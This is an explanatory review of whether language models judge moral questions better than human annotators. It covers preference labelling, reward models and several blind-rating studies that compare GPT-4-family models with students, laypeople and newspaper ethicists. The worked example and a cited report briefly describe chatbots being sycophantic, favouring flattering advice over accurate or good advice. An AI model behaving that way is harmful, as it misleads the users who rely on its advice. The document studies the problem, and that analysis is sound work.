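# Do Language Models Already Judge Moral Questions Better Than Typical Human Annotators?

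## The question and the terms it depends on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn most of their abilities from enormous amounts of internet text. Developers then adjust them using judgments from people, who are usually paid, about questions such as which of two answers is better, whether a passage is abusive, or whether advice could do harm. Some of these judgments are moral. Since 2023, several research groups have compared models' moral answers with people's and reported that the models do as well or better. If that is also true when models are compared with the ordinary people paid to label data, developers may be training models on moral judgments that are worse than the models' own.

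Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, made a bold version of the claim in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* (July 1, 2024). He credited language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations" and called their moral reasoning "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". He reasoned that a person can read only so many books and live through only so many social situations, while a model has been exposed to more or less the whole internet.

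Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, advised readers of the same article to be skeptical of two studies, neither of them peer-reviewed at that point. In these studies, people rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o at least as highly as advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. Marcus pointed out that ethical dilemmas typically have no straightforward right and wrong answers. He also distrusted the raters, many of whom were recruited online, because someone who reads quickly may have trouble accepting a reply that Appiah thought about for a long time. He thought it "wrongheaded" to treat the average of such casual judgments as more reliable than Appiah's own.

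Hagendorff and Marcus were addressing slightly different questions, and one can accept both positions. Hagendorff compared models with the average person, whereas Marcus objected to having the average person judge between a model and an expert. Marcus's objection even gives Hagendorff some support, since people too hasty to appreciate Appiah are probably too hasty to produce good moral training data. But if they are that hasty, their high ratings of the models are poor evidence that the models are good.

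### How human judgments enter a model

A freshly trained language model only predicts text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT and described an influential method for turning such a model into an assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators, a general term for people who label data or choose between model answers, usually for pay.

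The annotators first wrote demonstrations, or examples of good answers, for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. They also ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 further prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair gives a preference label, which records that an annotator judged one of two answers better. When evaluating the finished models, the annotators also gave single outputs yes-or-no labels, such as whether one "gives harmful advice" or "expresses moral judgment". Developers use comparisons because, as the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

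Preference labels reach the assistant by a detour. OpenAI used them to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Training adjusts these numbers until they predict the annotators' choices, on the assumption that

```
P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r_A - r_B))
```

If the two answers have equal scores, annotators should pick each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, they should pick A about 73% of the time. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that learned from demonstrations. Training therefore pushes the assistant towards whatever the annotators tended to prefer, whatever their reasons.

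The effect is large enough that annotators preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured "human values" more broadly. Even within that group, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, on prompts of every kind and not just moral ones.

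A model can now produce all of this material itself, and training text or labels made this way instead of by people are called synthetic data. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of his course on these methods, identifies GPT-4 as the turning point, because earlier systems such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to write or check training data. He says synthetic text has since largely replaced human-written demonstrations. Academic studies find that preference labels from models perform comparably to human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while a judgment from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent.

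### One preference label, worked through

Suppose a user writes that a close friend is having an affair. The user also knows and likes the friend's husband, and asks whether to tell him. (Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* opens with a similar question.) The annotator sees two candidate answers. Answer A advises the user to speak to the friend first, give her a couple of weeks to tell her husband herself, and tell him if she does not. The reason it gives is that he is making decisions about his life without a fact he would want to know. Answer B is longer and warmer. It praises the user's loyalty, says that nobody understands a marriage from outside, and recommends staying out of it.

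Suppose the annotator clicks B. The dataset records the question, both answers and her choice, but not her reason. She may believe on reflection that outsiders have a duty to the couple to stay silent. She may have skimmed the answers and liked B's tone. Or she may have liked B because it flatters, in which case her click slightly rewards sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on a study that found chatbots giving damaging personal advice in this way. Training raises B's score relative to A's whatever her reason was.

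An annotator's choice also depends on her instructions. OpenAI asked its annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious person could therefore pick B when labelling training data and A in the final evaluations.

A developer can produce the same line as synthetic data by sending the question and both answers to a model, asking which answer is better, and saving the output. The request may include written principles for the model to apply, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Manning's *Synthetic Data* describes that method as the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data for this kind of training. The resulting line has the same format as the annotator's, but whether its label is better remains an open question.

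### Value questions and three different tasks

The affair question is a value question, meaning that its answer depends on what is right, good or owed to somebody. People who agree on all the facts, including whether the affair took place, may still disagree about whether the husband is entitled to hear of it.

A developer might collect labels on value questions either to learn what people prefer or to find the better answer. A careful annotator is the authority on her own preference, and a model can at best guess it. But she can be mistaken about which answer is better, so the claim that models judge better than annotators only makes sense when the developer wants the better answer.

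Researchers also give models quite different tasks under the heading of morality. One is to detect moral content in a text, such as whether the remark "after everything he did for you" makes a moral appeal or merely describes. Another is to judge an act, for example by giving the verdict that keeping silent about an affair is wrong. A third is to give advice with reasons, which requires much more. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) divides moral reasoning into four abilities: spotting the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those against each other, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. Good advice about the affair requires all four, while detecting moral content requires very little of this reasoning.

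Skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another. On detecting moralization, *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) found that models rely strongly on surface cues and that human annotators catch more of the subtle or implicit cases, though the two groups clearly opposed each other on only twelve passages in the test set. A model's verdicts can also fail to match the reasons it gives. In Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), David Kidd described chatbots, outdated by then, that rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult but made the same choice in almost every trial. Anyone who saw only the ratings would have thought the chatbots were deliberating.

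Even within a single task, the choice of cases can change whether models or people score higher. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scored both on five aspects of moral competence, including whether they noticed that information was missing. According to the summary in MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4o beat non-expert people on four of the five when the cases came from standard published sets. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for picking out what mattered fell sharply. Standard cases may make the task easier by mentioning only what is relevant, which a user's message about an affair seldom does.

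### What "exceeds" can mean

Much of the evidence for the models concerns readers' preferences. Researchers show people an answer from a model and an answer from a person and ask them to choose between the two or score them. The sounder studies use blind rating, in which raters do not know whether a person or a model wrote the text. Blinding matters because the experiments in *A moral Turing test* found that participants agreed less with judgments they believed came from AI, whatever the true source. A machine passes what researchers call a comparative Moral Turing Test when raters judge its moral answers at least as good as a person's. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* uses a variant of this test.

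Labelling studies measure closeness to consensus. If seven of ten annotators read a post by someone who kept quiet about an affair and label the silence "wrong", that becomes the majority label, which researchers often treat as correct. After many posts, they can estimate each annotator's accuracy and compare the model's. The model's annotator percentile is the share of human annotators whose estimated accuracy it equals or exceeds. A model at the 90th percentile agrees with the majority more reliably than most annotators do. But if the seven are mistaken, the study counts a model that agrees with them as correct and the three dissenters as wrong.

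Testing whether a model's judgment is more correct requires a standard independent of both the crowd and the model, and as Marcus said, nobody has an undisputed one for hard value questions. Some answers are still better than others. On nearly any moral view, advice on the affair that never considered the husband would be worse than advice that did. Some researchers therefore want to grade the reasoning as well as the verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed existing evaluations in *Beyond Verdicts*. According to *Position* (2026), they found that even studies that examine a model's justifications typically rely on surface checks or subjective ratings, and do not test whether the reasoning supports the decision. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry, which it takes from work by Haas and colleagues and calls the facsimile problem. A model may imitate the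 surface form of moral reasoning without having stable underlying commitments.

Appiah suggested how a model could win on preference and consensus without being more correct. When the GPT-4 study's team wrote to him, he attributed their results to the AI's persuasiveness and its having found a "cultural average", Knowledge at Wharton reported in 2026. Advice at the cultural average would please many readers and match most majority labels, but it would be right about as often as the culture is.

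### Better than whom?

The lowest human standard of comparison is the typical crowdworker, an annotator recruited through an online platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific and paid per task. Because paying per task rewards haste, researchers look for speeding (answering faster than anyone could have read the material) and insert attention checks, questions with an obvious answer that catch people who are not reading. OpenAI's 40 contractors were not typical in this sense, since they had passed a screening test that covered, among other things, how well they identified potentially harmful outputs.

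The majority answer of a panel is harder to beat than a single annotator's answer. If five annotators each get a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time would then be more accurate than any one of the annotators but less accurate than their majority. The majority does better because combining answers cancels random errors, which differ from person to person. Combining answers does not remove systematic errors, which most annotators share.

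How models compare with trained experts depends heavily on the test. MoReBench is a collection of moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote checklists of the points a good analysis should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the free-form answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68 and 72 out of 100 against those checklists. Zhu and Lazar then had the models write checklists themselves, and these covered 84 to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists. They conclude that models know far more about morality than their free-form answers suggest. However, Mistral 7B v0.1, a much smaller and older model, reached 86% on the checklist task, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either listing moral considerations is easy for almost any model, or the automated judge that compared the lists overcounted matches. In both cases, a high score does not establish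 expert skill at weighing the considerations.

The people a model is compared with can also differ from the people who rate the answers. In the studies that Marcus criticised, the model was compared with an expert, Appiah, and crowdworkers were among the raters. For training data, the relevant comparison is with crowdworkers. A model that really gave better advice than Appiah would presumably also beat the typical crowdworker, but that inference is only as strong as the ratings it relies on.

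### Why the answer matters for training

Suppose a model picks the better of two moral answers 80% of the time, and a typical annotator does so 70% of the time. If a developer adds the annotator's labels to data the model could have labelled, those labels come from a less accurate source and may lower the quality of the whole dataset.

How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes. Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about AI feedback that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise but more bias. If that is right, human labels are useful even when each one is less accurate, because they can reveal errors the model makes consistently. The rule seems least reliable for moral questions, where annotators from similar backgrounds may well share their mistakes.

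The chapter from Manning describes hybrid pipelines, now in use, in which models do most of the labelling and people handle the hard or sensitive cases. Moral questions would likely be among those cases, on the assumption that people judge them better. If models already judge them better than the typical annotator, sending them to crowdworkers is a mistake, though sending them to a panel or to trained experts might still be right.

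## Blind ratings of moral explanations by models and by laypeople

In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a way to assess a machine's morality without first settling which moral answers are right. They adapted Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. In their Moral Turing Test, the conversation is only about morality. The judge might ask both parties whether to tell a friend's husband about her affair. The machine passes if the judge cannot identify it more often than chance.

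This version rewards talking well about morality rather than behaving well. Allen and his co-authors therefore considered a second version, in which the judge reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine have actually done, with identifying details removed. But a machine could reveal itself by behaving better than people do. If one party hands in every lost wallet and the other keeps a few, the judge will soon guess which is the machine, and the machine will fail the test because of its honesty. In the comparative version, the judge instead says whether one of the two is less moral than the other, and the machine passes if it is not judged the less moral one.

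Even this bar may be too low. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, recounts the worry that people often act immorally, and in ways we might not accept from machines. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that descriptions of actions are only words, and that someone can correctly call helping good without ever helping anyone. Their objection matters a lot for a robot but little for data labelling, which consists of judging things on paper. The bigger problem for labelling is that the comparative test lets the judge decide what counts as more moral, so if the judge is easily impressed, a machine can pass by being impressive.

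### GPT-4 against the best of 68 students

Eyal Aharoni of Georgia State University and eight colleagues seem to have been the first to run either test systematically, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, published in April 2024. They used explanations of why an act is or is not wrong instead of descriptions of conduct, so their study tests moral talk. Five of the ten acts they chose break a moral rule, such as robbing a man at gunpoint for drug money or shooting a dog. The other five break only a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant.

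The human answers came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, who explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong. Two trained raters then picked the best answers. They looked for at least 150 characters and at least one moral reason, and they also rated each answer's quality and how far they agreed with it. For GPT-4, the researchers used the first answer to each question instead of selecting the best. GPT-4's answers were originally much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to stay under 600 characters. Its answers then averaged 405 characters, still a quarter longer than the students' 324. The researchers also corrected the grammar on both sides and cut phrases like "in my opinion", which GPT-4 had used to open almost every answer.

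The pair of explanations for the armed robbery is an example of what the raters saw. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, that his intentions were wrong from the start, and that he had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. (The student added the detail that the victim was hard-working.) GPT-4 wrote that the robber's threat violated the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm. Both judged the robbery wrong and gave sensible reasons, so a rater choosing between them is mostly comparing how general the reasons are and how well they are worded.

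The raters were US adults on Prolific, representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and each earned $3. They saw the two answers side by side and chose between them on ten counts, including which they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous, with "no preference" as a third option. Of the 363 people who consented, 64 did not complete the survey and 13 failed an attention or comprehension check, which left 286. (The abstract gives 299, which matches the count before the researchers removed the 13.)

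The blinding appears to have worked. When the researchers asked afterwards who had written the answers, without hinting at a machine, more than half guessed undergraduates and only seven people suggested a machine.

### How strong the preference was

For each quality, a rater's score fell by one each time she chose GPT-4 and rose by one each time she chose the student, so over ten pairs it could range from -10 to +10. The median overall score, averaged over all ten qualities, was -1.40. A rater with that score who never answered "no preference" would have chosen GPT-4 about 57% of the time.

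GPT-4 did best on intelligence, with a median of -3, followed by rationality and agreement at -2. Raters also judged the writer of GPT-4's explanations to be more trustworthy, more virtuous, fairer and a better person, each with a median of -1. Ratings of compassion, emotion and bias did not reliably differ. The preference for GPT-4 was stronger for moral transgressions than for breaches of convention, which is some evidence that the preference was about morality.

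Aharoni and colleagues nevertheless report a large effect, r = 0.64. They do not define r in the main text, but the figure matches the usual formula for the test they used:

```
r = z / √N = 10.88 / √286 ≈ 0.64
```

Here N is the number of raters, and z measures how surprising the result would be if raters had no overall preference. The test computes z by ranking raters by the strength of their preference, ignoring its direction, and checking whether the ranks are concentrated on one side. The result depends on how consistently raters lean the same way, and hardly at all on how far they lean. If all 286 raters had leaned towards GPT-4 by the same tenth of a point, r would have reached its maximum of 1. The large r is therefore compatible with the modest median, because most raters preferred GPT-4, usually by a small margin.

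The size of the effect also calls for caution because all 286 raters read the same ten pairs. The statistics are good evidence that another 286 Americans would prefer the same ten answers from GPT-4, but much weaker evidence that raters would prefer its answers about ten other acts, or even ten new answers to the same questions. The researchers recommend sampling several responses to each prompt in future work because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next.

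### Telling which was which

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers told the raters that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance, but the typical rater got seven of the ten pairs right, and 80.1% got more than half right. GPT-4 therefore failed the original kind of Moral Turing Test but passed the comparative kind, which was designed to allow for that combination.

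The researchers suggest that raters may have recognized GPT-4's explanations by their higher quality. The data fit this only loosely. GPT-4's advantage in quality was greater on moral transgressions than on breaches of convention, so if quality were the clue, raters should have identified the machine more often on the moral transgressions. Instead, they were correct about 70% of the time on those and 73% on breaches of convention.

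Raters shown a list of possible differences most often ticked word choice and length (70% each). Their answers may be unreliable, because people can be wrong about why they made a choice and these raters gave their reasons after learning that a machine was involved. Still, if wording and length were noticeable enough to identify GPT-4, they could also have influenced the earlier ratings of quality. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply to the experiment, makes this argument.

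The raters put the chance that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint, and they were fairly unwilling to ask a chatbot for moral advice. The researchers also question whether GPT-4 has moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral transgressions from conventional ones, and that a model rated high on rationality but not on compassion could be compared to them.

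### A weaker model against other Americans

Students in a philosophy course are not typical adults, and GPT-4 was the strongest model OpenAI offered when the experiment took place. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with laypeople. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by the model and by other participants. They found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments more often. A second study in the paper compared GPT-4o with the columnist Appiah.

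The Decoder describes the differences as small and adds that participants often recognised the machine's text, as they had with GPT-4. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) likewise calls the model "slightly superior" to a representative American sample, but identifies it as GPT-4o. That summary covers both studies in one sentence, so it has probably applied the name of the second study's model to the first. Which model it was matters because a small win for GPT-3.5-turbo, which Lambert considers too unreliable to have written training data, suggests that a model does not need to be very good to match ordinary people on this kind of test.

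### Harder dilemmas, and evaluators who knew

In *A moral Turing test*, Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri used cases that are harder to judge than armed robbery. The paper came out in August 2026, but they collected their data between February and May 2024 and used two old models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

The researchers took 60 scenarios from the moral psychology literature. Some involve no moral question, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Some are "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The rest are "personal" dilemmas, in which the agent does the harm more directly, for example by pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a written justification, and the researchers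 ran each model 30 times on the same questions. Another 230 people each evaluated about 45 of the answers. They guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, earning a five-cent bonus for a correct guess, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

The evaluators did not know who had written each answer, but they knew that some came from machines and had a financial reason to think about which ones. This rating was therefore not blind in the sense used for the GPT-4 experiment.

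Raters correctly distinguished machine answers from human ones 64% of the time for text-davinci-002 and 71% of the time for text-davinci-003. The more advanced model was, if anything, easier to spot. One clue for both models was that they repeated the question's wording, opening a justification by declaring the act "appropriate" or not.

Evaluators agreed more with the human answers on non-moral questions and more with the machine answers on personal dilemmas, with no significant difference on impersonal dilemmas. The machine advantage on personal dilemmas was clear for text-davinci-003 but not statistically significant for text-davinci-002.

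Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may prefer the models on hard cases because the answers seem better reasoned. Another possible explanation is that the models give the majority verdict more consistently than people do. The study's measure of agreement averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification, and text-davinci-003 rejected personal sacrifices, as most people do, even more often than the human authors did. Suppose 70% of people would refuse to push the man off the bridge and the model always refuses. A randomly chosen evaluator would then agree with the model's verdict 70% of the time, but with a randomly chosen human author's verdict only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because some authors are in the minority. The model would gain 12 percentage points of agreement on the verdict even if its reasoning were no better.

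The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They did not sort the answers by moral position, so it is hard to separate agreement with a position from approval of how the writer defended it. Their vocabulary analysis also fits the explanation that raters were responding to the position itself. Words like "lives" and "save", which are typical of arguments for sacrificing one person to rescue many, predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement.

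The same effect could have occurred in the study by Dillion and colleagues, where raters also agreed more often with the model's assessments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that in earlier work Dillion's team found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. A model that tracks the common verdict, or Appiah's "cultural average", so closely should get more agreement than most individuals do.

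Part of the result reverses when the answers are sorted by what the evaluators believed about their source. Evaluators agreed less with answers they thought were machine-made, which is why blinding matters, and this held for all three types of scenario, including the personal dilemmas. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as favouritism towards one's own group. That may be right, but the evaluators formed their beliefs after reading the answers, so finding an answer cold or foolish may have led them to conclude that a machine wrote it. Under either explanation, an evaluator could like a machine's answer and attribute it to a person.

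The researchers also tried to hide which justifications came from text-davinci-002. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in one or two short sentences with the occasional typo, and showed the results to 77 of the 230 evaluators. Correct guesses about authorship fell below 60%, and on personal dilemmas the evaluators no longer favored the model's justifications. That change may not be due to style alone, because the instructions also capped each justification at 120 characters, which must have removed some of the reasoning.

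### Who the human authors were

Each of these experiments compared a model with a different group of people. Aharoni and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with the best answers from a class of 68, so a typical student would presumably have lost by more. But those answers were only a few sentences each, written by beginners in philosophy, and the researchers suggest that graduate students or faculty would make a harder test. The human explanations in the first study by Dillion and colleagues came from other American adults, which makes that study the most direct test of Hagendorff's claim about the average human.

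The 30 writers recruited by Garcia and colleagues come closest to the people who label data. They were Prolific users, 87% of them in the UK, and the researchers kept everything they wrote except answers with no clear yes or no. The experiments took 45 minutes on average. If that holds for the writers, each had about 45 seconds to read a scenario, decide, and write a justification. Even so, the models' advantage was least consistent in this study. The writers beat both models on the non-moral questions and roughly matched them on the impersonal dilemmas. The models' age might explain this, although GPT-3.5-turbo belongs to the same family.

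All of these authors wrote moral explanations from scratch, whereas annotators who supply preference labels only choose between finished answers, which is easier. A person could write a clumsy paragraph about the armed robbery and still choose reliably between two good ones. The raters in these experiments had the task most like an annotator's, but nobody checked their choices against any standard.

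It is unclear how well current models would do. Garcia and colleagues say that justifications from newer model families have improved substantially and that their own findings need re-testing. There is no known repetition of any of these experiments with a model from 2025 or 2026, though one may well exist.

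## Blind ratings of moral advice by models and by newspaper columnists

Newspaper columnists should be harder to beat than philosophy students or crowdworkers, because they give advice for a living. Their columns are also convenient for researchers, who can put a real reader's question to a model and ask people whether they prefer the model's answer or the columnist's.

Three studies have compared moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-4o with advice from newspaper columnists. In all three, raters who did not know who had written the advice liked the model's at least as much as the columnist's. The share who preferred the model's advice varied widely, from barely more than half to about three in four.

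### GPT-4 against ten advice columns

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) published the earliest of the three comparisons, *ChatGPT’s advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*. They chose ten well-known columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners, Ask a Manager and Appiah's The Ethicist, and drew five questions at random from each. On June 14, 2023, they gave the 50 questions to GPT-4, asking it only to respond, and kept its first answer to each. They then removed anything that identified the author, such as "I am a chatbot".

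The 404 raters came from Mechanical Turk. Each read one question with both answers and chose which answer was more balanced, more complete, more empathetic, more helpful, and better. After the raters had made these choices, the researchers told them that a computer had written one of the two answers and asked them which one.

Raters favored GPT-4 on all five qualities, and 54% correctly identified the machine, no better than chance for a sample of this size. But GPT-4's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' 142, so the raters may just have been rewarding length. The researchers therefore ran a second survey with 401 raters and told GPT-4 to use fewer words than the columnist had. Its answers now averaged 143 words. Raters still favored them on all five qualities, and 49% identified the machine.

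Howe and colleagues show the exact preference rates only in a chart, but one can recover them from the test statistics. For the second survey, which had 400 usable responses, the statistic for "better" was t = 10.2, which gives

```
share = 0.5 + 0.5 × t / √(t² + 399) = 0.5 + 5.1 / √503 ≈ 0.73
```

About 73% of raters thought GPT-4's answer was better. By the same calculation, 69% thought it was more empathetic, 74% more helpful, 75% more balanced and 77% more complete. The first survey's statistics suggest that at least 77% thought GPT-4's longer answers were better.

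These margins are much larger than the one Aharoni's team found when they compared GPT-4 with the best answers from a class of philosophy students, where the typical rater favored GPT-4 only slightly. Professional columnists are unlikely to be worse at moral questions than beginners in philosophy. The subject matter explains part of the difference, because many of the columnists' questions were about etiquette or office life rather than right and wrong. The researchers in the columnist study call them social dilemmas and were mainly interested in whether GPT-4 could convey empathy. The columnists' style probably matters too, since a brisk reply written to entertain readers may seem thin or unkind to someone judging how well it helps the person who wrote in.

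In the second survey, 85% of raters said they would rather have a human than a computer answer a question of their own. Since 73% had just judged the computer's answer better, at least 58% must have done both. They did not know which answer was the computer's, so they were not necessarily contradicting themselves. Howe and colleagues suggest that people might be more willing to consult ChatGPT if they knew it had written the answer they liked.

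### GPT-4o against The Ethicist

Only five of those 50 questions came from The Ethicist. Dillion and colleagues used that column alone in their second study, which made for a harder comparison because its writer, Appiah, is a professional philosopher. According to The Decoder, 900 American participants rated advice from GPT-4o and from Appiah on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but their ratings of nuance did not differ significantly between the two.

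Readers rated Appiah's advice only level with GPT-4o's on nuance, where a philosopher's training might be expected to help most. But the differences on the other measures were small. The published abstract describes GPT-4o's advice as "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct". The title of the spring 2024 preprint made the stronger claim that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance", whereas the title of the 2025 article says that the model "rivals" the ethicist "in perceived moral expertise". The later wording fits the evidence better, because the study measured readers' perceptions of the advice.

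GPT-4o may already have read Appiah's answers to some of the questions, because its training data extended past their publication dates. Participants could also often tell which advice came from AI, unlike the raters recruited by Howe's team. GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which The Decoder reports may explain part but not all of its advantage.

### GPT-4 writing in Appiah's style

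The third comparison, from *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), dealt with both complications. Its pilot study, in September and October 2023, used 20 dilemmas that The Ethicist had published after GPT-4's release that March, so GPT-4 could not have seen Appiah's answers to them. The prompt also included one of his other replies so that GPT-4 would write in a similar style.

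GPT-4's training data included many of Appiah's earlier columns, and Terwiesch told Scientific American that "it had learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". The study therefore compared Appiah with a model that was imitating him, and any high ratings GPT-4 received may partly reflect what it learned from his columns.

Marcus had objected to letting hasty online raters judge a philosopher. This study partly answers him, because it used three groups of raters:

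- 100 people from Prolific, who each received $15;
- 69 business students (MBAs) at the Wharton School, who took part unpaid;
- 17 people with experience of ethical questions, drawn from a panel of academics, pastors and a rabbi, who received $250 each for themselves or a charity.

The raters did not know who had written the advice. Some saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7, while others saw two pieces side by side and had to choose the more useful one. The researchers discarded answers that came too quickly.

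Raters scored GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher than Appiah's for usefulness on average (d = 0.08, or 8% of a standard deviation), which is not a reliable difference. The data are compatible with anything from a 0.26-point advantage for Appiah to a 0.48-point advantage for GPT-4. A large advantage for Appiah is therefore unlikely, at least on this scale and with these raters, but the result does not show that the two were equally useful.

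Raters who had to choose picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time, which is just enough to be statistically significant. Only the Prolific group showed a significant preference when the researchers analyzed the groups separately:

| Raters | Chose GPT-4's advice | Plausible range for a typical rater |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 59.6% | 53–67% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43–60% |
| Ethics scholars and clergy | 55.5% | 34–75% |

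The ranges are the 95% confidence intervals from the paper's regressions, converted from odds to percentages. The range for the scholars and clergy is wide because only 11 of them made these choices. They may have preferred GPT-4's advice as strongly as the laypeople did, or clearly preferred Appiah's. Meincke and colleagues later write that their pilot "established" that experts value the two kinds of advice equally, but a sample of 11 is too small to establish this.

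Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, says that people who saw both answers "could not tell the difference", but the raters did not try to identify which answer was GPT-4's. The paper reports only which advice they found more useful. A rater could recognize GPT-4's prose and still find its advice as useful as Appiah's.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025), licensed mental health clinicians compared GPT-4's answers with those of experts in a Swedish newspaper's psychology column. The clinicians could not tell which were which, and rated GPT-4's as comparable or superior in scientific quality and empathy. But their expertise was in psychology, so we can't infer much from their ratings about whether ethicists would rate a model's moral advice as highly.

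The pilot is also relevant to the use of human labels in training. The three groups chose the more useful of two answers, which is how annotators produce preference labels, so they in effect labelled the same set of answer pairs. If the Prolific users usually chose the same answer as the scholars and clergy, a developer could save money by hiring Prolific users. The overall percentages don't show whether they did. If two groups each picked GPT-4's answer in six of ten pairs, they might have picked it in the same six, or they might have had only two in common and disagreed about the other eight. Finding out would require comparing the groups' choices pair by pair, and Meincke and colleagues do not report that comparison.

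### Preferences before and after reading the advice

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues tested whether people would accept moral advice from a machine. A journal approved their plan in September 2024, before they collected the data, which makes it harder to adjust an analysis until it produces an interesting result. They assigned 642 Prolific users to three groups, and each participant considered five of the same 20 dilemmas.

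One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. Another group read both pieces of advice, correctly labelled as Appiah's or the AI's, and chose the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time. The last group read the same advice without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

The comparison between labelled and unlabelled advice is the easiest result to interpret because the dilemmas, advice and question were identical. The difference of about seven percentage points must come from the labels or from chance, and chance is unlikely (p = .005). The usefulness scores changed in the same direction. With labels, participants scored Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's. Without labels, they scored GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

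The larger jump, from 27.4% to 46.8%, is harder to interpret because Meincke and colleagues departed from their registered wording, and the groups ended up answering different questions. Participants who saw no advice said whom they would like to hear from, while those who read the advice said which piece was more useful. Answers to those two questions can differ widely. In an earlier study by Howe and colleagues, most raters judged the computer's answer better but still wanted a human to answer their own question. Meincke and colleagues attribute the jump to people seeing how good GPT-4's advice was, but they acknowledge that the change of question may explain some of it.

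A programming error caused another departure from the plan: participants never saw the attention checks that were supposed to follow each dilemma. The only remaining check was a question at the start that asked people to write the sum of 3 and 2 as a word, which could not detect whether they later skimmed the five dilemmas.

The researchers say that inattention may have added noise and made the effects look smaller. If the inattentive participants clicked at random, they changed the blind result only slightly. For example, if a fifth of the choices were random, the rest would have favoured GPT-4's unlabelled advice about 55% of the time, compared with 53.7% overall. But participants who skimmed may have chosen whichever answer seemed smoother or friendlier at a glance, which would shift the result in one direction instead of adding noise.

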